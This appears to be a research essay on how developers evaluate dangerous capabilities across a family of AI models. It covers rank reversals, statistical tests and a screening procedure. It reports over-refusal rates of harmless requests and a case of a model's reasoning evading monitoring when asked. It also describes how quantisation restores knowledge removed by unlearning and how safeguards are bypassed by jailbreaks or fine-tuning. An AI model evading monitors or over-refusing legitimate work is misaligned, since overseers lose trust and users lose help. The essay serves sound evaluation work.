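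More recent data from frontier models support the same conclusion as Epoch's. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Zhu extracted three factors from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, although there were too few data to rule out no fall at all. Part of what looks like general ability may therefore be the difference between old and new models, which doesn't help to order siblings released on the same day.

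Researchers disagree about the number of further factors. Zhu's review of earlier work includes an analysis of 29 models that found three and another of 60 models that found eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover enough different abilities for factor analysis to work. Anyone who uses a general factor to order a family should therefore check that the benchmarks used to calculate it include tasks like the dangerous one.

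### How well general scores predict dangerous capabilities

Ren and colleagues found rank correlations between their general score and accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, of 0.875 in biology, 0.811 in chemistry and 0.860 in cybersecurity. (They report these as negative numbers because they count hazardous knowledge as a low safety score.) Models of that period with higher general scores usually had more hazardous knowledge, although knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs.

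The problem is clearest in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory. It also notes that models can solve some genetic-sequence benchmarks using simple features such as sequence length. A model could score highest on such a benchmark without being better at biology.

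One component can explain nearly all the variance in scores even when some tasks rank the models differently. In cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues found that one component explained 95% of the variance across 23 tasks. But in each of two pairs of very similar tasks, the two tasks ranked the ten models differently. In one pair, models had to rate the severity of software flaws, and in the other, they had to work out who was behind an attack. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was only 0.29 and 0.24 for these pairs. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.24 means that the two tasks put 38% of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

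Much of the disagreement came from differences in scoring rules, such as whether a task gave partial credit or accepted another name for the same hacking group. A common component can explain nearly all the variance and still leave the order of similar models uncertain, because their order depends on small differences, while most of the variance comes from the large gaps between strong and weak models.

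The best evidence concerns long tasks that a model carries out alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the relationship between general ability and time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the rest. General ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

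Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Zhu ran a stricter test on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, including Terminal-Bench. For each one, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the models' results on the other 11 benchmarks. An average of those results explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, so the average had lost some useful information. The improvement is modest, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

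General capability scores are a poor guide to propensities. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to three kinds of jailbreak tended to fall as general capability rose, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found only a weak relation between that tendency and general capability. There may also be no common safety factor to order models by, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks.

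### Why a high correlation is not an order

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. The index's correlations with its own benchmarks had a median of 0.90, partly because their scores go into it, and the lowest was 0.46. Correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 support an order less strongly than they may seem to, because the chance of a reversal also depends on how far apart the models are.

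Suppose each model has a proxy score, such as its place on a general index, and a target score on the dangerous capability. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean across a population of models, and are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then a model with proxy score *x* has an expected target score of *r·x*. Its actual target score varies around this with variance 1 − *r*².

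Now take two models from this population, one of which leads the other by *d* standard deviations on the proxy. Its expected lead on the target is *r·d*. Both models vary independently around their expected scores, so the variance of the lead is 2(1 − *r*²). The order reverses if the actual lead is below zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−*r·d* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

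| Correlation *r* | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 24% | 8% |

With a correlation of 0.9, a gap of two standard deviations makes a reversal very unlikely, but a gap of half a standard deviation leaves the chance at nearly one in four. Zhu's figure of 77% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. At that level, the chance of a reversal is about 10% for a gap of one standard deviation and 26% for a gap of half a standard deviation.

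The correlation and the standard deviation must come from the same population of models. It is easy to take them from different populations by mistake, because published correlations often come from models released years apart. METR's time horizons, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Suppose the correlation across such a population is 0.9, and the proxy scores in a developer's own family are half as spread out. A gap of one standard deviation within the family is then only half a standard deviation in the wider population. The chance of a reversal at that gap is 23%, but a developer who combined the wider population's correlation with the family's standard deviation would report 7%.

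The formula may overstate the chance of a reversal between siblings. If they share training data and methods, they probably share strengths and weaknesses too, as the Claude models do in Epoch's second component. If their departures from their expected target scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the lead is half as large, and with *r* = 0.9 and a gap of 1, the chance of a reversal falls from 7% to 2%. A developer who wants to rely on this should show that siblings' departures are similar, using earlier families tested on both benchmarks.

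A larger family makes a reversal more likely. If four untested models each have a 7% chance of beating the reference model, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 28%. The formula doesn't apply to a model trained for the dangerous task, since that model is no longer an ordinary draw from the population. It gives only the chance that the untested model is ahead, and that chance matters most when the reference model is already near the threshold.

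### Testing the order directly

A developer can compare its own models on tasks close to the dangerous capability instead of relying on a correlation from other models, but getting enough data is difficult. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack a simulated network called a cyber range. In one comparison, one model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10.

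This result does not establish an order, even though one model succeeded twice as often as the other. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly between the two sets of runs about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Even if the true success rates were 60% and 30%, evaluators would need more than 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would then know the order on one simulated network, but the order might differ on another.

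Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. Such a finding is therefore weak support for leaving one of them untested. Looser comparisons have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative capability assessments", which may check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that Meta's coding model performs "at or below the level of" similar open models in its chemical and biological tests. To test such a claim statistically, evaluators have to decide how much better the new model could be before the difference matters.

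A *non-inferiority test* can show that the models are ordered. Medical researchers use this kind of test to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Here, it is used to show that the reference model is not worse than another member of the family by more than a margin δ. The other member has to take the test used for the comparison, which needs few resources, but it can skip the resource-intensive one.

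The test starts from the assumption that the other member's success rate is higher than the reference model's by δ or more. Evaluators reject this assumption only if a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the difference is below δ. If the other member is better by δ or more, evaluators have at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. With too little data, the comparison usually fails and the member needs the full test.

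The amount of data follows from a standard formula. If both models have a success rate of *p*, the number of independent items each must attempt is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)² / δ².

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error of 5%, and 0.842 to a power of 80%, meaning that two equally good models will pass the test 80% of the time. With success rates near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is about 1,240. It falls to about 310 if the margin is 10 points, or if the margin stays at 5 points and the reference model is truly 5 points better.

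Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than that. With the same error and power, and success rates near 50%, OpenAI's 350 virology questions would support a margin of about 9 points. Its 60-question biology test would support a margin of about 23 points, which is too wide to be much use. Related questions also give less information than independent ones. OpenAI's 52 laboratory protocols yield 156 questions, but a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three questions about it wrong.

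Giving both models the same items and comparing their results item by item can reduce the number of items needed. If one model succeeds and the other fails on only 20% of items, about 500 items are enough for the 5-point margin. That level of disagreement is often realistic for sibling models, which tend to fail the same items.

To order a whole family, evaluators compare the reference model with each of the other members and require every comparison to pass. Because all of them must pass, each comparison can use the same standard as a single test. Statisticians normally use a stricter standard for each test when they run several, because more tests raise the chance of a false result. Suppose the overall claim is false because one member, *b*, is better than the reference model by δ or more. Evaluators can accept the claim only if *b*'s comparison passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The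 other comparisons can only add chances to reject the claim, so the overall error stays at or below 5% however large the family is.

However, a family of good models is more likely to fail when it must pass several comparisons. If five comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, all five would pass only 33% of the time. The comparisons share a reference model, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. To guarantee 80% power for the whole set, each comparison needs 96% power, which raises the requirement from about 1,240 items per model to about 2,300.

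Passing all the comparisons shows that no member is better than the reference model by δ or more on the cheap test. A member could still be better by less than δ, so the developer has to allow for that lead when setting the ceiling, as it does for the gap *g* in the previous section. It also has to convert the lead into units of the dangerous capability, because 5 points on a set of virology questions could correspond to a much larger difference in the laboratory.

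## Cases where the order fails

A *rank reversal* is a task on which a model that is weaker overall does better than a stronger one. If that task is close to the dangerous capability, a reversal can invalidate a ceiling claim, because an untested model may be able to do what the reference model couldn't. Reversals have several causes, and most leave signs an evaluator can look for.

### Different strengths at the frontier

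In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, led the Epoch Capabilities Index. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows it scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If both models answered all 2,500 questions, the standard error on that gap is about 1.4 points, so luck doesn't explain the gap, although different search tools might explain some of it.

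Other results in the announcement show larger reversals between other pairs of models. (A dash means that OpenAI listed no score.)

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 58.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 37.3% | 19.1% |
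| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 42.4% | 30.4% | 22.0% | 30.3% | – |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 88.0% | – | 12.5% | 55.9% | – |

Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Fable 5.1 by 36.7 points on Terminal-Bench but leads it by 6.4 points on DeepSWE, though both tests involve programming. An evaluator with only the Terminal-Bench scores would have seen no reason to test Flash.

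The comparison between Opus 5 and Sol matters more for safety. Opus 5 scored higher on all five coding measures for which OpenAI lists both models, but lower on all three cybersecurity tests. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Sol led by 43.4 points. Someone who used coding ability to predict hacking ability would have chosen the wrong reference model. OpenAI ran Astra on the exploit tests without its production safeguards. If Opus 5 still had its safeguards, refusals may explain part of the difference.

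One warning sign was that two general indices ranked different models first. Epoch's index put Astra first, but the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, put it behind three Claude models. When reasonable ways of averaging scores give different winners, the models probably have different strengths, and evaluators should treat each possible winner as maximal.

Unequal effort can produce an apparent reversal. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Inkling scored 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, compared with Sonnet's 11%, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench, compared with Sonnet's 30%. Sonnet ran at medium effort and produced about 31,000 tokens per task across Artificial Analysis' index, while Inkling produced about 150,000. Evaluators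 would have to run Sonnet at higher effort before treating the FrontierCode result as a real reversal.

Newer models still have different strengths. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, with a score of 65. But according to TecAdmin, Anthropic's own table shows that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

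### Reversals inside one developer's range

Reversals between one developer's models should be rarer, but they still happen, especially between generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench but scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable work. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of them. Sol also kept the top rating for the quality of its presentations.

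Some reported reversals are too small to trust. Terra scored highest of the three GPT-5.6 models on OpenAI's 60-question biology test. OpenAI notes that the older GPT-5.5 did even better and suggests that noise may be the reason. With 60 questions, Terra's score of 84.1% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 75% to 93%, which includes the 80% threshold and probably the scores of several other models.

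Even within biological design, GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5, scored above Sol on one test and below it on another. It scored 16.5% to Sol's 13.7% at designing DNA sequences, but 0.0% to Sol's 7.6% at picking out proteins that bind. If the 550 DNA tasks are treated as independent, the 2.8-point gap on them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so GPT-5.5 Pro may not really be better at DNA design.

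Size and price also don't reliably predict which model is more capable when the models come from different generations. On OpenAI's hacking exercises, the lower-cost Terra beat GPT-5.5, an earlier flagship, while Luna beat GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 reports that this small model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from a larger class. When a family spans several release dates, evaluators therefore need to compare its newest small models directly with its oldest large ones.

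### Specialised training

Further training on one kind of task is the most predictable cause of reversals, because the developer is trying to improve one ability more than the others.

The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist rather than a general-purpose model. Another specialist, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in late 2026, and PYMNTS describes it as OpenAI's most capable security model. It found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI limited it to approved security customers. An upper bound on the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's models would have to account for GPT-6 Cyber, even if a general-purpose model scores higher on every general index.

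Small models can gain a lot from specialisation. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports results from an automated process that adapts an open model to a customer's problem. Noeri started with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, and compared the adapted system with Claude Opus 5.5 at its best listed setting.

| Test | Adapted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
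| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% ± 1.1 | 55.4% ± 1.2 | 10.6 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4% ± 3.8 | 35.8% ± 3.8 | 14.6 points |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5% ± 2.9 | 18.5% ± 2.8 | 22.0 points |

The margins are standard errors, and each lead is between about 2.7 and 6.5 times its own standard error, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain any of them. But Noeri sells this process, ran the comparison itself, and chose which use cases to publish. It also improved the *harness*, the software around the model, and it isn't clear that Opus 5.5 received comparable help. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from training the model.

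That last objection matters less for a ceiling claim than it seems to, because an attacker can improve the harness too, and the ceiling has to hold for the model and its harness together. If anyone can download a model's parameters, a test of the unmodified version gives little evidence of what the model could do after a specialist modifies it.

General benchmarks may not reveal this kind of reversal, since the specialised model can look ordinary on all of them. Training records are more informative, so evaluators should ask the developer which members it has trained further on tasks related to the danger, and test each one separately. If customers can fine-tune the models, evaluators can fine-tune the smallest member themselves and see how much its score rises.

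### Scores that fall with size

Sometimes a larger model does worse because it is larger. In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and awarded prizes to 11 tasks.

In one task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to give the usual first digit, 3. In another task, the model must write a famous saying with a different last word, and larger models tended to complete the saying as they had seen it in training. In both cases the larger model has learned a pattern more thoroughly, and following that pattern gives the wrong answer.

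In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues soon tested the same 11 tasks on larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, a pattern they called *U-shaped scaling*, and on the remaining task it only rose. The recovery may occur because models become capable of following the distraction in a task before they are large enough to ignore it.

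These models are very old, and the tasks mostly test whether a model follows unusual instructions, so the results are weak evidence that a small model today could be better at building weapons than a large one. They matter more for claims about a family's floor, because on a U-shaped task a mid-sized model performs worst, and testing the smallest model wouldn't reveal that floor. Evaluators also have to test sizes in between, as they do for harms that peak in the middle of the range.

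### Scores that fall with longer reasoning

The same problem can arise between settings of a single model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. Some were trivial counting questions with irrelevant details added, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, given a probability that the apple is a particular variety. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but were more inclined to apply a familiar solution to a problem that only looked familiar.

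Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the tasks don't show how common the effect is. But the effect has also appeared in evaluations that developers use for their own models. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model has five hours to improve a smaller model by further training. OpenAI found that at higher reasoning efforts its models sometimes focused too narrowly on the score they were trying to raise, and did worse as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrects an earlier statement that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort. The best result came at "high".

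More reasoning usually helps, or at least doesn't hurt. In Noeri's results on the three tests above, most of the score differences between one effort setting and the next were smaller than the standard errors, but neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.2 Sol ever scored lower at a higher setting.

Even so, these exceptions weaken the reasoning behind OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6, which relied on maximum effort to give an upper bound on capabilities. If a score peaks at a lower setting, the result at maximum effort understates what the model can do. Evaluators can address this by testing several settings and using the highest score, as OpenAI did for the benchmarks in its Astra announcement. When the full test is too expensive to repeat, they can run a smaller version at each setting to find the peak. Taking the highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates the model's ability, which is safe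 when estimating an upper bound but not a lower bound.

### Compression and distillation

If a developer has trained a model to forget something dangerous, a test on the full version may not cover every compressed copy, even though compression normally makes a model slightly worse.

Training a model to forget, or *unlearning*, often changes its parameters only slightly, because larger changes would damage its other abilities. *Quantisation* compresses the model by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values. If unlearning changes a parameter by much less than the gap between those values, the parameter often rounds to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

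Suppose the parameters lie between −1 and 1. Rounding to 4 bits allows 16 values, spaced about 0.133 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.333 and the change disappears. For parameters spread evenly over the range, a shift of 0.02 survives about 15% of the time. With 8 bits, the allowed values are 17 times closer together, and every shift of that size survives.

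In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. A test of the full-precision model would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone, even though a quantised copy small enough for a cheaper computer still had most of it.

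The model before unlearning is a better reference model for this family, because quantisation mainly restores capabilities it already had. If that model stays below the threshold, a quantised version of the unlearned model is unlikely to cross it. If the safety argument depends on the unlearning itself, evaluators have to test the quantised versions too. Anyone can quantise an open model, but users of a closed model can only get the quantised versions that its developer serves.

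Distillation can also cause reversals. The smaller model, or student, may learn one of its teacher's skills so well that it beats much larger models that had no such teacher. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also released a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The small model scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek listed GPT-4o at 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the small model scored 33.8%, well behind GPT-4o's 49.9%.

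Both models are long out of date, but the mechanism still applies. A distilled model will probably stay below its teacher on the skills it copied, so the teacher belongs in the family and is usually the one to test. If the developer leaves the teacher out, perhaps because it was never released, the strongest remaining model may not be an upper bound for the student.

### Small models and the Mythos findings

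A dispute in 2026 shows that an evaluator can easily mistake success on part of a task for a reversal of the models' order on the whole task. In April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, citing several old and serious bugs. AISLE, a security company, then gave small open models code containing some of those bugs. It reported that all eight models it tried, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected the leading example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

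AISLE gave the small models only the relevant code, and critics objected that this removed much of the difficulty. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a large body of software, while the small models only had to recognise it in a short extract. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them dangerously flawed, it would raise about 500 false alarms even if it always recognised the flaw. A fair test would include sound code, such as the flawed function after its developers had repaired it.

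Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search hardened software for flaws, breadth of search was less of an obstacle than deciding which leads deserved deeper investigation and turning crashes into usable exploits. Detecting a bug in an extract tests neither of those last two skills.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a system that uses AI to find and fix flaws, and it argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it benefits if customers believe its model is uniquely capable. AISLE's experiment doesn't show that small models are at least as good as Mythos Preview, because a test that all eight models pass is too easy to rank them.

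A small model's failure to attack a whole program alone may not set a ceiling on what it could contribute to an attack. Someone with good search software could split the program into extracts, have the cheap model check each one, and use other tools to discard false alarms. An evaluator who wants to rule this out should test the small model inside such a system.

### Propensities

Developers can have some confidence in how a family's models are ordered by capability, but the models' propensities often don't follow that order. Anthropic's card for Haiku 4.5 gives how often four models responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

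| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.72% ± 0.20 | 4.26% ± 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% ± 0.21 | 0.02% ± 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% ± 0.22 | 0.02% ± 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% ± 0.29 | 0.08% ± 0.09 |

These results don't show that larger models are less safe. Anthropic found no significant difference between the two Haiku models, and the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is well within the margins of error. Only Opus 4.1 differs clearly from the rest, and a single model doesn't establish a trend. Haiku 3.5 scored high, but it also refused about one harmless request in 23, including a question about the warning signs of radicalisation that parents should look for.

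The order changed when Anthropic tested the models in conversations of up to 15 turns, in which a user led up to the harmful request gradually. Haiku 3.5, which had looked safest on single requests, failed up to 25% of the time in some areas of risk, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any. Models can therefore rank differently on different tests of a propensity, even when the tests are all meant to measure the same thing.

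Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 tools. They varied how many steps each task required and how well it concealed its purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 57.9% of the harmful tasks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 39.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and the larger GPT-5 refused nearly the same share, 76.0% and 77.9%. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the smallest refused the fewest, 16.0%.

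Two versions of Qwen3-235B also differed greatly. The standard version refused 74.4% of the harmful tasks, while the version trained for extended reasoning refused 27.2%. Ma and colleagues rated these two as the most capable of the eight models, and concluded that general capability had no simple relationship with safety. In their view, capability magnifies the tendencies a model already has, because a capable model that fails to refuse can carry out more of the harmful plan.

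Their study also shows how a model can seem cautious because it lacks ability. Some models refused more often on tasks with more steps, apparently because they couldn't plan the task and their failure counted as a refusal. When Ma and colleagues told the models which tool to use at each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 78.1% of the harmful tasks and Flash 73.1%, whereas Flash had refused more often without this help. An evaluator comparing refusal rates should therefore check that each model could complete the harmful task if it tried.

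Some newer results show the more capable model behaving better. On OpenAI's own test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 2.4%, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. However, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when OpenAI explicitly asked it to evade monitoring.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the model's alignment risk very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Yet the card's summary, as edited by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, says the model behaves substantially better than Sonnet 4.6, but worse than more capable recent models. A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose more risk if it can do more damage when it misbehaves.

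Mowshowitz finds it unsurprising that a smaller model matches its developer's wishes less well, since matching them also takes ability. That may explain why more capable models sometimes do better on these tests, but the Gemini and Qwen results show that they don't do so reliably. A claim about how every member of a family behaves needs a behavioural test of every member at each reasoning setting. These tests are often cheap enough to make that practical.

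### Which reversals matter near a threshold

A reversal breaks a ceiling only if the reference model is at or below the stated level *L* and another member is above it. This means the other member's lead, *c(m)* − *c(r)*, is larger than *L* − *c(r)*, the reference model's distance from that level. A small reversal just below *L* can therefore change the decision, even though a large one far below *L* may be harmless.

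GPT-5.5 Pro led Sol by 2.8 points in DNA design, but Sol was 76.3 points below the 90% threshold, so the lead doesn't change the conclusion even if it is real. A reversal among models above the threshold doesn't matter either if every member of the family gets the same safeguards. All three GPT-5.6 models passed the High threshold on OpenAI's hacking exercises, and their order didn't affect that classification.

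The viral shell test is a closer case. Sol's correlation was 0.529, so a family member that scored about 13% higher would reach the threshold of 0.6. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528, even though Sol was clearly ahead of it on many other tests. This suggests that general capability is a poor guide to which model would do best on this test. OpenAI had little evidence from the test that Terra or Luna would score higher than Sol, but their lower general capability is also weak evidence that they wouldn't. Running the test on both would settle the matter more convincingly than another general benchmark.

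Specialised training is the greatest concern near a threshold because it can put a model far ahead of its siblings on the task being tested. If a specialist could gain as much on a dangerous task as Noeri reported on Harvey LAB, a fine-tuned sibling could cross the threshold even if the reference model scored 15 points below it. Ordinary differences between siblings are usually smaller, and a moderate margin may cover them.

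## Choosing the models to test from a large family

A claim about the ceiling of a family's capabilities requires testing every maximal member, but a general ranking can miss some of them. When a family has dozens of variants, evaluators can use quick tests and training records to find the ones that need the full test.

### A procedure for a ceiling claim

1. List every model and setting that the claim covers. The list should include reasoning settings, versions with fewer safeguards, compressed copies, fine-tunes and any checkpoints that someone could still run. If a rule defines the family, the developer lists the members that exist and states the limit on later ones.

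2. Group the variants that share weights, the parameters that training produced. Product names are a poor guide, because two names can refer to one model and one name to two. A quantised copy can stay with its original unless the safety argument depends on unlearning. A distilled model needs a group of its own.

3. Screen all the variants with cheap benchmarks in each risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity. Every variant should get the same questions and equal elicitation.

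4. Keep the maximal members for each area. Evaluators should drop a variant only if another one clearly beats it on every benchmark in that area.

5. Add any member with specialised training related to the danger, whatever its general score.

6. For each model that remains, run the full test on the version with the fewest safeguards, at the setting where it does best.

Working through one risk area at a time keeps the fourth step manageable. If eight models' scores on two benchmarks were unrelated, about 2.7 models would be maximal on average. With four unrelated benchmarks, the average would be 5.8, and the screen would save little testing. Real benchmarks are correlated, so fewer models are maximal, but comparing models across all risk areas at once still keeps some that no single area requires.

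For a floor claim, evaluators keep the minimal members instead. They also test the version with the most safeguards if people will rely on it, because refusals can lower its score.

### Why the safeguards have to come off

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one that has no safety measures and refuses no requests. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a pre-mitigation version may never have existed. In that case the developer has to make one, called a *helpful-only* model, for the tests.

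Attackers can get around safeguards by jailbreaking the model, fine-tuning it through the developer's own service, or stealing its weights. A ceiling measured only on the safeguarded version could turn out to be too low as soon as one of these methods worked. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test the safeguarded version as well, to measure how well the safeguards work.

A label such as "helpful-only" doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped refusing. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some tests of its Llama 3.1 generation as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without giving a refusal rate. These models are now old, but evaluators should still count the refusals in the full test and report them.

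In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its weapons tests. OpenAI mentioned such variants for GPT-5 but didn't specify which tests used them. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the institute listed scaffolding, tools, prompting and repeated attempts, but no helpful-only variant.

Safeguards can also distort the screening results. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studied two families of open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that removing safeguards raised dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Comparing safeguarded versions may therefore understate how much more capable the larger models are. Evaluators can avoid this by screening helpful-only versions, or by using harmless questions that models rarely refuse.

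### Eight variants reduced to three

Suppose a developer has eight variants built on four sets of weights and wants to make ceiling claims in cybersecurity and biology. The developer made one of the models, Coder, by further training a copy of another, Medium, on security work. The models and scores are invented.

| Variant | Cyber 1 | Cyber 2 | Biology 1 | Biology 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high effort, no safeguards | 62% | 55% | 70% | 58% |
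| Large, high effort, safeguards | 48% | 40% | 52% | 45% |
| Large, low effort, safeguards | 39% | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Medium, no safeguards | 50% | 44% | 66% | 64% |
| Medium, safeguards | 41% | 37% | 55% | 53% |
| Small, no safeguards | 33% | 25% | 45% | 38% |
| Small, 4-bit copy, no safeguards | 31% | 24% | 44% | 36% |
| Coder, no safeguards | 57% | 49% | 40% | 35% |

Within each set of weights, one variant scores highest on all four benchmarks. The remaining candidates for testing are the versions of Large, Medium and Coder without safeguards, and the uncompressed version of Small.

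In cybersecurity, Large scores higher than the other three on both benchmarks, so it is the only maximal member. In biology, Large leads Medium by 4 points on one benchmark and trails it by 6 on the other, so both are maximal. Small is not maximal in either area.

Evaluators would exclude Coder too, but they add it to the cybersecurity test because the developer trained it for security work. Quick benchmarks often consist of short exercises, and Coder's extra training may have helped more with long attacks than with these. Large also leads Coder by only 5 and 6 points on the benchmarks. If each benchmark had 500 independent questions, each lead would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the leads would be weak evidence for leaving out a specialist.

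Three variants remain. Large needs the full test in both biology and cybersecurity, Medium only in biology, and Coder only in cybersecurity. That makes 4 full tests instead of 16. At 20 business days each, total testing time falls from 320 business days to 80.

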